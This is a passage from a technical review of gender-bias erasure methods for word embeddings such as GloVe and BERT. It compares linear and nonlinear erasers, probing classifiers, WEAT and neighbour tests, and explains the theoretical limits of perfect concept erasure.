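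They also tried removing the first k principal components of the ten pair differences, for each k from 1 to 10, and found no significant effect on the probe. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier 80.7%. Ten principal components of ten vectors normally span the same space as the vectors, so removing them should have the same effect as removing the ten differences. The discrepancy may arise because common software for principal components first subtracts the average of its input. For pair differences, that average is mostly gender, so the components would then describe everything about the pairs except what they share. This is only a guess, but the result is weak evidence against hard debiasing until someone explains it.

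### LEACE

R-LACE searches for its direction by trial and error, while LEACE calculates one. Two classes have the same mean exactly when every coordinate of the vectors has zero covariance with the label, which *LEACE* shows in one line:

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ])

Here Zⱼ is 1 if a word belongs to class j and 0 if not. Since every class has some words in it, the covariance is zero only if the mean of coordinate i within the class equals its overall mean. An eraser therefore has to make these covariances zero, and LEACE is the one that does so while moving the vectors least, in mean squared distance. Its formula is

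r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

where μ is the mean of all the vectors. The matrix W "whitens" the vectors, which means that it rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions without correlations between them. Q picks out the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the label, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

Without the whitening, this would be mean projection, which also guarantees equal means, as *LEACE* points out. The whitening preserves information when the removed coordinate correlates with one that stays. For example, let the points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have label 1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have label −1. The first coordinate is independent of the label, and the second is the sum of the first coordinate and the label. An orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE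 replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, the best available guess at its value without the label, and this reduces the mean squared distance to 1.

For the four words, LEACE reduces the mean squared distance only slightly, from 0.369 to 0.365. It puts "captain" and "hairdresser" at (0.05, 0.05) and "rookie" and "receptionist" at (−0.05, −0.05). Even the eraser that changes the vectors least flattens the second axis when that axis correlates so closely with the labels. The gender tests in *LEACE* use BERT vectors of biographies, so they don't show how large the reduction would be on GloVe.

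The published results for linear probes on the GloVe words are as follows:

| What the eraser removed | Classes | Probe accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 100 | Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020 |
| Ten hand-picked pair differences | 2 | 80.7 | Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020 |
| Ten rounds of INLP | 2 | 54.4 | Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020 |
| 14 rounds of INLP | 2 | 50.5 | Haghighatkhah and colleagues |
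| 35 rounds of INLP | 2 | 49.3 | Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020 |
| One direction, by R-LACE | 2 | almost 50 | Ravfogel and colleagues, 2022 |
| One direction, by mean projection | 2 | 50.6 | Haghighatkhah and colleagues |
| 12 rounds of INLP | 3 | 34.9 | Haghighatkhah and colleagues |
| Two directions, by mean projection | 3 | about 34 | Haghighatkhah and colleagues |

### How many dimensions gender has

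*Null It Out* puts the number of gender directions at "dozens to hundreds". Two years later, Ravfogel and colleagues presented their R-LACE result as evidence against this, because removing one dimension (k = 1) had removed all the gender information that a linear classifier could use. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi, June 2026) concludes that bias in word embeddings is "not purely low-rank", meaning that a few directions don't contain all of it.

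Much of the disagreement arises because INLP counts the directions that predict gender, while R-LACE looks for the fewest that have to be removed. In the four-word example, either axis alone classifies the words perfectly, so two directions predict gender, but removing one well-chosen direction still brings a linear probe down to 50%. Finding many predictive directions is therefore compatible with finding that removing one is enough.

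The answer "one" is also partly a result of having only two classes. With two classes, removing the difference of means always gives linear guardedness in the sense of *LEACE*, even if the labels are random. The GloVe experiments also showed that accuracy fell to about 50% on words that the eraser had not seen. Equal means don't guarantee this, as the example of the four clusters showed.

The number of rounds INLP needs to bring a gender classifier close to chance varies between experiments. Haghighatkhah and colleagues needed 14, but in the R-LACE experiments, which used a different classifier setup, accuracy was still above chance after 20. The later rounds may not remove gender at all. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed that 35 rounds of INLP improved the embedding on SimLex-999, a test of how well the similarities between vectors match human judgments, raising the correlation from 0.373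 to 0.489. They suggested that many words have a large gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that the improvement comes mostly from having fewer dimensions, whichever ones are removed. Most of it came between rounds 8 and 14, when the probe was already near chance, so they replaced the later rounds with projections along random directions. Mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave an average of 0.478, eight rounds of INLP followed by 27 random projections gave 0.486, and random projections alone gave 0.447. These results are good evidence that INLP's later rounds are a poor guide to how many dimensions gender has. The later rounds also do some harm. When the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words were checked, INLP had changed 43 of the 120, and mean projection had changed 8.

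Kresin and colleagues took a third approach, computing the principal components of the differences between gendered pairs rather than training classifiers. They did this in GloVe, word2vec and FastText, another static embedding. The first component explained about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. They must have used more than the standard ten pairs, because ten differences have at most ten components, which together would explain all the variance. Their 48% therefore doesn't contradict Bolukbasi and colleagues' figure of more than half.

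Removing the first component brought direct bias to nearly zero, which Kresin and colleagues take as evidence that direct bias lies in very few dimensions. But direct bias is measured by projecting onto a gender direction, so removing that direction has to bring the score close to zero, however much gender information remains elsewhere. They also argue that bias is spread more widely, because WEAT scores didn't follow the same pattern and each further component they removed moved the vectors more. This shows that the first component doesn't contain every association with gender, but not how many dimensions those associations occupy.

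### What depends on the labels

The three answers depend on the labels to different degrees. Kresin and colleagues' answer doesn't use word labels, but it depends on which pairs they chose. For R-LACE and mean projection, the number of directions depends only on the number of classes, while the direction itself depends entirely on which words are in each class. INLP's number of directions depends on the labels, the classifier and when one stops.

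*Null It Out* explains that earlier methods treated the direction he − she as the information to remove, whereas INLP uses that direction to label words and then removes whatever correlates with the labels. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that all such methods are limited by how representative the labelled words are. Here the labelled words come from the two extremes of the he − she direction and very probably include many first names. If male names often belong to athletes and female names to actresses, sport and film will predict the labels, and an eraser will remove some information about both.

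One can estimate which direction an eraser will remove. Suppose the word vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and let h = he − she. The means of the words at the two ends of h then differ along Σh, which is the same direction as h only if a word's score on h is uncorrelated with everything at right angles to h. For the four words, h lies along (1, 0), but Σh lies along (0.065, 0.14), mostly along the second axis and nearly parallel to the actual difference of means, (0.5, 1.1).

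The 80.7% accuracy that remained after removing the ten pairs is therefore the most informative number in the table. It can't simply result from how Ravfogel and colleagues defined the labels, because he − she was among the directions they removed. Other parts of GloVe also vary with the he–she score. But this may be true of any direction in GloVe, since its dimensions are unlikely to be independent. One could test this by labelling the words at the two ends of cat − table, removing ten differences between similar pairs, and measuring a probe's accuracy. If it were also about 80%, the remaining accuracy in the gender test would reflect how GloVe vectors are spread out in general, and "many subtle ways" of encoding gender would be the wrong explanation.

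## Why classifiers and neighbour tests disagree about erasure

When a linear probe's accuracy falls to 50%, no straight boundary separates the male-biased words from the female-biased ones, but the words of each group may still lie close together. Researchers check for this with what Levy and colleagues call indicator tasks, which compare the vectors directly without training a classifier. The common ones in work on gender are WEAT, two-way clustering and the neighbour test. The neighbour test in particular can show a lot of remaining bias in the same erased vectors where a linear probe detects none.

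### How the three tests work

WEAT takes two groups of target words, X and Y, and compares how closely they lie to two sets of attribute words, A and B. To test whether men's names are closer to career words and women's names to family words, X holds eight men's names, Y eight women's names, A eight career words and B eight family words. Each target word w has a score

s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

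where a runs over A and b over B. The effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

and lies between −2 and 2. To see whether chance could explain the difference, one pools the sixteen names, divides them into two groups of eight in every possible way, and counts how many divisions give a larger difference than the real one. There are 12,870 divisions, and the share that beats the real one is the p-value. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that neither number means what it would in a psychology experiment, because the "subjects" here are words.

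Two-way clustering tests whether the biased words fall into two groups when the gender labels aren't used. The usual algorithm, k-means, starts with two points as centres, assigns every word to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its words and repeats until nothing changes. The researcher then calculates the share of words whose cluster matches their original label. According to *Double-Hard Debias* (2020), which uses this measure to evaluate a newer debiasing method, 0.5 means that the words cluster at random, and values closer to 1 mean stronger bias.

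Gonen and Goldberg introduced the neighbour test, which has four steps:

1. In the original embedding, score every word along the gender direction and label it male-biased or female-biased.
2. In the changed embedding, find a target word's nearest neighbours, usually 100 of them.
3. Calculate the percentage of these neighbours that were labelled male-biased in step 1.
4. Do this for many target words, and correlate the percentage with each word's own score from step 1.

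The labels have to come from the original embedding, because after a projection every word scores zero on the direction that the projection removed.

### Gonen and Goldberg's results

Gonen and Goldberg compared two debiased embeddings, hard-debiased word2vec and GN-GloVe, with an ordinary version of each. Zhao and colleagues had trained GN-GloVe to keep gender in a single coordinate. Gonen and Goldberg clustered the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words. They also took the 2,500 most biased words on each side, trained a support vector machine with an RBF kernel on 1,000 of these 5,000 words, and tested it on the other 4,000. This nonlinear classifier roughly labels a new word according to the labels of nearby training words.

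| Test | Word2vec, original | Word2vec, hard-debiased | GloVe, original | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender (%) | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Nonlinear classifier (%) | 98.25 | 88.88 | 98.65 | 96.53 |

"Lipstick on a Pig" reports WEAT results for men's and women's names on three contrasts: career and family, mathematics and the arts, and science and the arts. In that order, the p-values were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467 after hard debiasing, and 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064 for GN-GloVe. All six are below the usual 0.05 threshold, so the associations remained under both methods.

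Little changed because, as Gonen and Goldberg point out, most pairs of words keep almost the same similarity when one direction is removed. For vectors of length 1, the gender direction contributes (w·g)(v·g) to the cosine of w and v. The average occupation in the Google News embedding has a gender component of about 0.08, so for two such words that lean towards the same gender, the contribution is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. Subtracting that will rarely change which words are nearest. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that the clusters also remain because removing the differences between a handful of word pairs guarantees nothing about gender differences outside those pairs.

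The tests rank the two methods differently, with GN-GloVe doing better on clustering and worse on everything else in the table. K-means searches for the division that makes the two groups most compact. In GN-GloVe, that division may follow gender less closely, even though a classifier trained on the labels can still predict gender easily.

Hard debiasing fails both the neighbour test and the linear classifier test. Two-way k-means separates its clusters with a flat boundary halfway between the two centres, so if the clusters match gender for 92.5% of the words, a linear classifier can do at least as well on those words. The two tests began to give different results with erasers designed to defeat linear classifiers.

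### INLP on the same tests

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated these experiments in 2020 on GloVe vectors after 35 rounds of INLP, their method of repeatedly training a linear classifier and projecting away the direction it uses. The overlap between clusters and gender fell from 100% to 0.31% on the V-measure, which is 100% if the clusters match the gender labels exactly and 0% if they are unrelated to them. Gonen and Goldberg reported accuracy instead, so the figures aren't directly comparable. If both clusters are the same size, an accuracy of 92.5% corresponds to a V-measure of about 62%, and a V-measure of 0.31% to an accuracy of about 53%.

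This is a big improvement on hard debiasing, but it isn't independent of the linear probe's fall to 49.3%. K-means also divides the points with a flat boundary, so it can't separate the labels if no flat boundary does.

After INLP, all three WEAT associations lost significance, with p-values of 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761. Much of this reduction seems to have little to do with gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared INLP with mean projection, which removes only the difference between the two class means. On the career, mathematics and science contrasts, mean projection left WEAT scores of 0.173, 0.191 and 0.110, and INLP left 0.008, 0.084 and −0.310. They then added 34 random projections after the mean projection and repeated this 500 times. On average, the resulting scores matched INLP on career, were slightly higher on mathematics and were close to zero on science, where INLP had overshot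 zero. Random projections alone slightly raised the scores in most cases. So one projection aimed at gender is necessary, but removing random dimensions after it can achieve what INLP adds.

On the neighbour test, the correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734 after INLP, and Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that much of the bias by neighbours remains. Mean projection gave nearly the same score, 0.745, although it replaces far fewer of a word's neighbours than INLP does. Apparently the new neighbours are biased towards the same gender as the old ones.

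Hard debiasing lowered the same correlation from 0.747 to 0.606, a slightly larger drop than INLP's. The two results come from different embeddings and vocabularies, so the difference is weak evidence that hard debiasing works better.

If the neighbour test measured remaining gender information that linear probes miss, INLP should do much better than a method that leaves the clusters almost intact.

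Nonlinear classifiers gave conflicting results after INLP. A small neural network could still recover most of the labels, but an RBF classifier of the kind Gonen and Goldberg used did no better than chance. The RBF classifier may have failed because its setting for how near a training word must be to count no longer suited the projected vectors. After R-LACE, which searches for the single direction whose removal most reduces a linear classifier's accuracy, Ravfogel and colleagues found that both kinds of nonlinear classifier exceeded 90% accuracy on the same GloVe words.

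### R-LACE on BERT vectors

Levy and colleagues found the sharpest disagreement. They applied R-LACE to BERT vectors from sentences without explicitly gendered words, and ran a linear probe, WEAT and the neighbour test before and after:

| Measure | Original BERT vectors | After R-LACE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, accuracy (%) | 99.95 | 48.7 |
| WEAT, effect size | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Neighbour test, correlation | 0.638 | 0.601 |

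The probe detects no remaining bias, but the other two tests show that it is almost unchanged. Levy and colleagues conclude that gender bias survives in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't detect.

Four clusters with matching labels in opposite quadrants are linearly guarded in the sense of *LEACE*, yet every word's neighbours share its label, so the neighbour test gives the highest possible score. But the clusters could just as well be topics, say science and sport for the male-biased words and fashion and childcare for the female-biased ones. Whether a high score shows surviving gender bias therefore depends on how the test is designed.

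Levy and colleagues projected every vector onto a gender direction in the original BERT space. They tagged the 10,000 vectors at one end feminine and the 10,000 at the other end masculine, and kept these tags for all later tests. Fixed tags are necessary, but they limit how far the correlation in the neighbour test can fall. The target's score and each neighbour's tag stay the same, so the correlation can change only if erasure gives the target different neighbours. An eraser that disturbs the vectors as little as possible, as it should, will leave most neighbours in place.

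Each of the 10,000 vectors also represents one occurrence of a word, so if "captain" occurs in twenty sentences, it has twenty vectors. The nearest neighbours of one will often be some of the others, which probably lean the same way because they are the same word, and the neighbour test counts them as evidence of bias. Levy and colleagues don't mention excluding such neighbours. They report p-values of 0 for both results, but with this many vectors even a tiny association would be significant, and repeated words aren't independent observations.

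For WEAT, they used only the career and family words. They also tried the lists for the arts, mathematics and science, but found no bias on those even before erasure. Leaving those lists out is reasonable, because one can't test whether erasure removes a bias that wasn't there, but the result then rests on a single pair of short lists.

The words compared with those lists are a bigger problem. Gonen and Goldberg used names, which carry gender themselves. Levy and colleagues describe their targets as words suspected of bias, which presumably means the tagged words. Gender isn't needed to explain why "president", from the masculine side, is closer to "executive" and "management" than "lipstick", from the feminine side, is.

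On GloVe, where the targets were names, R-LACE roughly halved the effect size. It fell from 1.69 to 0.78 for career and family, from 1.57 to 0.80 for mathematics and the arts, and from 1.63 to 0.77 for science and the arts. This is what one would expect if the BERT version mostly measured topic. But the model and the kind of vector also changed, so the comparison can't establish that it did.

### What a WEAT effect size can't show

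Even with better targets, an unchanged effect size doesn't mean that the association is as strong as before. Suppose the words in X have scores of 0.3 and 0.1 and those in Y have −0.1 and −0.3. The means differ by 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so d = 1.79. If an eraser shrinks all four scores to a tenth of their size, the difference and the standard deviation shrink equally, and d is still 1.79. If the scores become 0.02 and 0.02 against −0.02 and −0.02, d rises to 2, its maximum, although the means now differ by only 0.04. The fall from 1.17 to 1.13 is therefore compatible with a large reduction in the association. Levy and colleagues would have needed to report the difference in means as well to show whether the association had weakened.

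Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, prove that WEAT's effect size, d, reaches its extremes only when all the words within each group have the same score. When they compared two selections of stereotypically male and female job titles in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the selection whose two groups were easier to tell apart had the lower effect size. They recommend using WEAT to confirm that a bias exists, not to measure how large it is, and say it can't prove that a bias is absent. INLP's non-significant p-values therefore don't prove that it removed the bias.

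Levy and colleagues call an effect size above 0.8 high, a convention from psychology that works poorly for short word lists. When sixteen words are divided into two groups at random, the effect size d has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so chance typically produces a "medium" effect. After R-LACE, the effect size remaining on GloVe was 0.80, with a p-value of 0.062.

Word frequency can distort WEAT as well. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that for word2vec and GloVe, a word that is equally associated with two attribute words in the text gets a score of zero only if the attribute words are equally common. This is because frequent words have longer vectors, and the cosine divides the dot product by length. If w has length 1 and a dot product of 3 with both x and y, but x has length 10 and y has length 12, the cosines are 0.30 and 0.25, so w seems more strongly associated with x. This matters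 little for pairs such as "man" and "woman", which have similar frequencies, but lists of career and family words may not be as closely matched.

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) attributes these problems to a change in how researchers used WEAT. Caliskan and colleagues designed it only to indicate that such associations exist. Later researchers followed what the paper calls "a somewhat muddy logical journey" and used it to predict how biased a system would be.

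### Topic or gender

Ravfogel and colleagues raised the main objection to the neighbour test in a footnote to *Null It Out*, three years before Levy and colleagues' experiment. If words about science and technology originally lean male, "chemist" will still have male-biased neighbours after a perfect erasure, because chemists have to do with science. The test labels neighbours by their bias before erasure, so it registers bias even if gender no longer affects which words are close.

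Lists of neighbours support this. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022), which introduced SAL, another linear eraser, prints the three nearest GloVe neighbours of 13 words before and after removing gender. Of the 39 neighbours, 37 are the same. "Parliament" keeps "parliamentary", "mps" and "elections", as it should. But "ruth" also keeps "helen", "esther" and "margaret". All three are women's names, but they are also all somewhat old-fashioned English names, and we can't tell from the list alone which resemblance keeps them close to "ruth".

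"Nurse" is a clearer case. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) compared its neighbours under several methods. In the original word2vec, they included "prostitute", "seamstress" and "schoolteacher". After hard debiasing, they included "housekeeper" and still included "schoolteacher". With the paper's own method, the top 20 included "clinic", "hospital" and "patient". Nurses work in clinics, which explains that neighbour, but nothing similar explains "housekeeper", so the neighbour test does seem to pick up some stereotype. However, this is only one word, and the paper judged the neighbours by eye.

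Gonen and Goldberg would probably answer that the distinction between topic and gender matters less than it seems. They think a system is unlikely to discriminate because "nurse" is close to "she". They see a greater risk that a résumé-screening program will learn from biased hiring decisions to favour certain male-associated words, and then to favour nearby words too. The effect on an applicant is the same whether those words are close because of topic or gender. This is a good argument against treating a linear eraser as protection from discrimination. It doesn't show that the eraser left gender behind, and an eraser that prevented all such generalization would have to separate even related words such as "chemist" and "physics".

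### Probes use topic too

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can rely on features unrelated to the concept even when the concept's features alone would give it perfect accuracy.

In a small example, the first coordinate is gender and the second is topic. Two male-biased words lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two female-biased words at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). Topic averages zero in both groups, and gender alone classifies every word correctly, with the nearest words at a distance of 1 from the boundary. But a support vector machine selects the boundary with the widest margin. Giving gender and topic equal weight puts all four words at a distance of 1.41, so it selects that boundary instead. Topic widens the margin because it agrees with the label for the two words closest to the gender-only boundary.

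INLP then removes the direction (1, 1). The words at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both move to (0, 0) and lose their topic along with their gender. The other two move to (2, −2) and (−2, 2), so they keep part of their gender, which is now mixed with topic. Kumar and colleagues prove that later rounds can't undo this damage, and that enough rounds can shrink the vectors to nothing. Mean projection would do better here because the two groups' means differ only in gender. It would have the same problem if the groups also differed in topic on average, as they very likely do when the words are chosen from the two ends of he − she.

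Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so removing it should have left them unchanged. One classifier detected whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words such as "never" as the concept. The others classified tweets, with the writer's gender or race as the concept. Whenever the concept's labels were correlated with the task's, INLP eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to guessing and the tweet classifiers to less than 60% accuracy. Stopping INLP early could leave a classifier relying on the concept. On artificial data where the two labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier had begun to do so by the time its accuracy dropped, and changing the concept in the text shifted its predictions by about 25 percentage points.

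Kumar and colleagues also examined adversarial training, in which a model learns to do its task while preventing a probe from predicting the concept. On the contradiction task, the probe's accuracy fell only to about the rate at which the two labels agreed, not to 50%, because the features needed for the task still predicted the concept that often. They note that even reaching this level doesn't prove that the concept is gone.

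These experiments used sentences and tweets, not single words, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose topic alone correctly predicts the gender label of 70% of the biased words. If an eraser removed only gender, a probe would still reach 70% accuracy. If the probe's accuracy falls to 50%, the eraser has also removed the linear information about topic. The 48.7% that Levy and colleagues report may therefore mean that the eraser removed too much, while their neighbour correlation of 0.601 may reflect topic information that an eraser should keep.

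### Controls that could separate the two

The cat − table control for probes would also be easy to run for the neighbour test. If the correlation for that direction also stayed near 0.6 after erasure, the gender result would mostly reflect neighbouring words' similarity in nearly every respect.

Comparing each word with others on the same topic would test the "chemist" objection directly. If 70 of the 100 neighbours of "chemist" are male-biased and 70% of all science words are too, topic accounts for the whole figure. If 85 are male-biased, topic leaves 15 unexplained. Correlating this excess with the words' original gender scores would give a neighbour test that largely controls for topic. The topics would have to come from outside the embedding, for example from a dictionary's subject categories, because otherwise gender could influence the grouping. They would also have to be narrow, since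 "nurse" and "surgeon" both belong to medicine but appear in different contexts within it.

*Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) sorts the neighbours of several profession words into those that are close because of gender and those that are close for other reasons. Its premise is that debiasing should push away only the first group. This becomes difficult with "socialite", whose neighbours "businesswoman" and "heiress" counted as gender-based but barely moved after debiasing. The paper attributes this to how much the meaning of "socialite" depends on them.

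The most convincing control would be a new embedding trained on text in which "he" is swapped with "she", "father" with "mother" and so on in a random half of the passages, so that every occupation appears equally often with both genders. Chemists would still appear with laboratories, but no longer more often with men. Running the neighbour test on this embedding, with labels from the original one, would show how much correlation topic produces without gender. If the correlation were about 0.6, R-LACE would have had almost nothing left to remove from the neighbourhoods, and if it were close to zero, Levy and colleagues would be right that the bias survived. Retraining BERT would take a lot of computation, but training word2vec or GloVe takes little. Levy and colleagues did calculate a best attainable score for their other test case, grammatical information, but for gender they compared R-LACE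 only with the original vectors.

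## What nonlinear erasure removes and what it costs in word meaning

A nonlinear classifier can still predict the gender labels of GloVe words after linear erasure. A small neural network predicted 85.0% of them correctly after INLP and more than 90% after R-LACE. After LEACE, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports 96.3% accuracy, averaged over five runs of a standard neural-network classifier from scikit-learn.

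LEACE probably leaves the most gender information because it changes the vectors least. With three classes (male-biased, female-biased and neutral), it removes only two of the 300 dimensions. When Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022) reran INLP in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, it removed 90 dimensions, and a neural network could still predict the gender class with 86.3% accuracy.

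An early method of nonlinear erasure was to compute nonlinear features of each vector, such as products of its coordinates, and run a linear eraser on those. Each choice of features corresponds to a function called a kernel. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) tried this on GloVe and BERT and concluded that gender isn't confined to the space of any one kernel. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) tested such an eraser on GloVe and found that a neural network could still predict gender with 63.5% accuracy.

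### Spreading out the words of each gender

Chowdhury and Chaturvedi instead train a neural network to move words of the same gender away from one another. Their method, FaRM, measures how spread out n vectors are by the number of bits per vector that it takes to store them with a precision of ε:

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) ZᵀZ)

Here Z has one row per word and d is the number of dimensions. For vectors of length 1 in two dimensions, with ε² = 1/3, R is 1.4 bits if they all lie along one line and 2 bits if they vary equally in both directions.

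FaRM works as follows:

1. Pass every word vector through a network with four layers.
2. Scale the results to the same length, since otherwise the network could increase R just by making the vectors longer.
3. Calculate R separately for each class, average the results in proportion to class size, and add R for all the words together.
4. Adjust the network to increase this sum, and repeat.

Once the vectors for each gender's words point in every direction, the two groups should overlap. In the original experiment, a neural network's accuracy at telling them apart fell to 53.9%.

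That result is not guaranteed, because R depends only on how much the vectors vary in each direction. Suppose the male-biased words lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the female-biased words lie halfway between them on the same circle. Both groups then have the highest possible R, yet a nonlinear classifier can separate them perfectly.

Chowdhury and Chaturvedi also tried subtracting R for all the words instead of adding it. The accuracy of a neural network probe fell further, to 49.8%, but the erased vectors occupied only 2 of the original 300 dimensions. Judged by probe accuracy alone, this nearly empty embedding would look better than the one they recommend.

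Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues designed KRaM to prevent such a collapse. It also rewards distance between words with the same label, but it adds a penalty if R for all the words changes from its value before erasure, so the whole set should neither shrink nor expand as the words move. KRaM lowered accuracy on GloVe to 52.6%. It can also erase properties that vary by degree, which FaRM can't do directly.

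### Matching the distributions

LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, goes back to projections but chooses them by a stricter criterion than equal means. It compares the whole distribution of male-biased words m with that of female-biased words f, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = mean k(m, m′) + mean k(f, f′) − 2 × mean k(m, f)

with k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²). The function k is 1 for two words at the same point and approaches 0 as they move apart. MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

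LEACE, a linear eraser, would leave the four clusters at (±1, ±1) unchanged, because diagonally opposite clusters share a label and the two genders therefore have the same mean. But with σ² = 2, the average of k is 0.57 within each gender and 0.37 between them, so MMD² is 0.40. Dropping the second coordinate leaves both genders at 1 and −1, which reduces MMD² to zero. LEOPARD therefore has to discard one coordinate even though neither predicts gender on its own, and the discarded coordinate may also contain a lot of unrelated information.

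The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. LEOPARD then adjusts a matrix step by step to reduce MMD², with a penalty for deviating from a true projection, and finally replaces the matrix with the nearest true projection. It works better if LEACE equalizes the means first. With 125 dimensions left, a neural network reaches 51.8% after LEACE and LEOPARD, compared with 65.6% after LEOPARD alone, apparently because LEOPARD doesn't remove strong linear signals well by itself.

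A linear probe fell close to chance after one dimension was removed, but a neural network did so only after 175 were removed. A projection can only discard whole directions, so when the label depends on combinations of them, it discards other information too. The higher count therefore doesn't mean that gender fills 175 dimensions.

### What perfect erasure has to remove

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information any eraser could keep. Let X be the original vector, A the gender label and Z the erased vector. H(X) is the average number of bits it takes to identify a word's vector, and H(X|A) is the number it takes for someone who already knows the label. I(Z; X) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X. If Z reveals nothing at all about A, then

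I(Z; X) ≤ H(X|A)

An eraser can reach this limit in a small example with four equally common words, where x₁ and x₂ are male-biased and x₃ and x₄ are female-biased. Identifying a word takes two bits, one of which gives its gender bias. An eraser that maps x₁ and x₃ to one point and x₂ and x₄ to another keeps only the other bit.

The example works because the two genders have the same pattern of frequencies. If x₃ were instead three times as common as x₄, the first point would be more common among female-biased words and would carry some information about gender. To prevent this, the eraser would have to randomly send x₃ to the second point a third of the time. It would then keep 0.66 bits, below the limit of 0.91.

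Perfect erasure of the GloVe gender labels need remove only one bit of information about a word's identity. Identifying one of 15,000 equally common words takes 13.9 bits, or 12.9 if its gender label is known. But an eraser could remove only that one bit and still lose much of the words' meaning. It could pair each male-biased word with a female-biased word at random and put both at the same point. "Captain" might then share a point with "lipstick", and few words would keep sensible neighbours.

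A separate argument shows that perfect erasure must remove some meaning when that meaning is correlated with gender. Suppose that 70% of male-biased words and 30% of female-biased words concern sport, and that the two groups are the same size. After perfect erasure, any classifier using the erased vectors must answer "sport" equally often for both groups. If it answers "sport" for half of each group, it misclassifies at least 20% of the words, and no other rate gives a lower minimum. If topic and gender were unrelated, the minimum would be zero.

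*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* derives erasers from this theory. They reached the limit on artificial data in which both groups had the same distribution. On GloVe, they left less gender information than FaRM and KRaM while preserving a similar amount of the original vectors.

### Reshaping each class separately

MUtE, the method of Saillenfest, applies the same idea to continuous vectors. Instead of pairing individual words, it reshapes each class until all classes have the same distribution:

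1. Train a classifier to predict whether a word is male-biased, female-biased or neutral.
2. Rotate all the vectors together.
3. In each coordinate, replace a word's value with the value at the same percentile of a standard bell curve, calculating the percentile within the word's predicted class.
4. Repeat with a new rotation.

If a male-biased word has a higher value than 84% of male-biased words in some coordinate, its new value is 1, because 84% of the bell curve lies below 1. A female-biased word that ranks equally high among female-biased words also gets 1. Words of the same predicted class stay distinct, so in principle MUtE removes only the class. The first round mostly shifts each class to a common centre, so a male-biased word tends to land near the female-biased word that was one fixed step away from it, rather than near a random one. Saillenfest stopped after 100 rounds on GloVe,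 when a neural network could do no better than guess.

The GloVe test suits this method unusually well. Its labelled words come from well-separated ranges of the gender direction, so the classifier in the first step makes almost no mistakes. In a full vocabulary, many words lie near the boundary between two classes, and the method could treat two words with almost identical vectors differently. On artificial data with overlapping classes, Saillenfest found that misclassified examples ended up in the wrong place.

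### Word similarity before and after erasure

Two measures show how much else an eraser has changed. WordSim-353 is a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, and the score is the rank correlation between their ratings and the cosines. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* used 196 of the pairs. Neighbourhood overlap, which Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues introduced, compares the nearest half of all the words before and after erasure and gives the share that stayed the same. Random vectors would score 0.50. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports these results on GloVe:

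| Eraser | Dimensions left | Gender accuracy (%) | Neighbourhood overlap | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 298 | 96.3 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| FaRM | 295 | 52.7 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 289 | 53.7 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD alone | 75 | 57.3 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 275 | 87.3 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 125 | 51.8 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
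| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 25 | 50.1 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

FaRM and KRaM achieve low gender accuracy but lose much of the word meaning. Their overlap is 0.62 to 0.67, and random vectors score 0.50, so only a quarter to a third of the agreement beyond chance remains. LEACE followed by LEOPARD does better on both measures and also leaves less gender information for the probe to find.

The low gender accuracy of FaRM and KRaM may also be partly due to the probe. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* objects that both methods train functions that are invertible in principle, and the table shows that they leave nearly all the dimensions in use. A sufficiently powerful classifier might learn to undo the erasure, but this probe was trained for at most 20 passes through the data.

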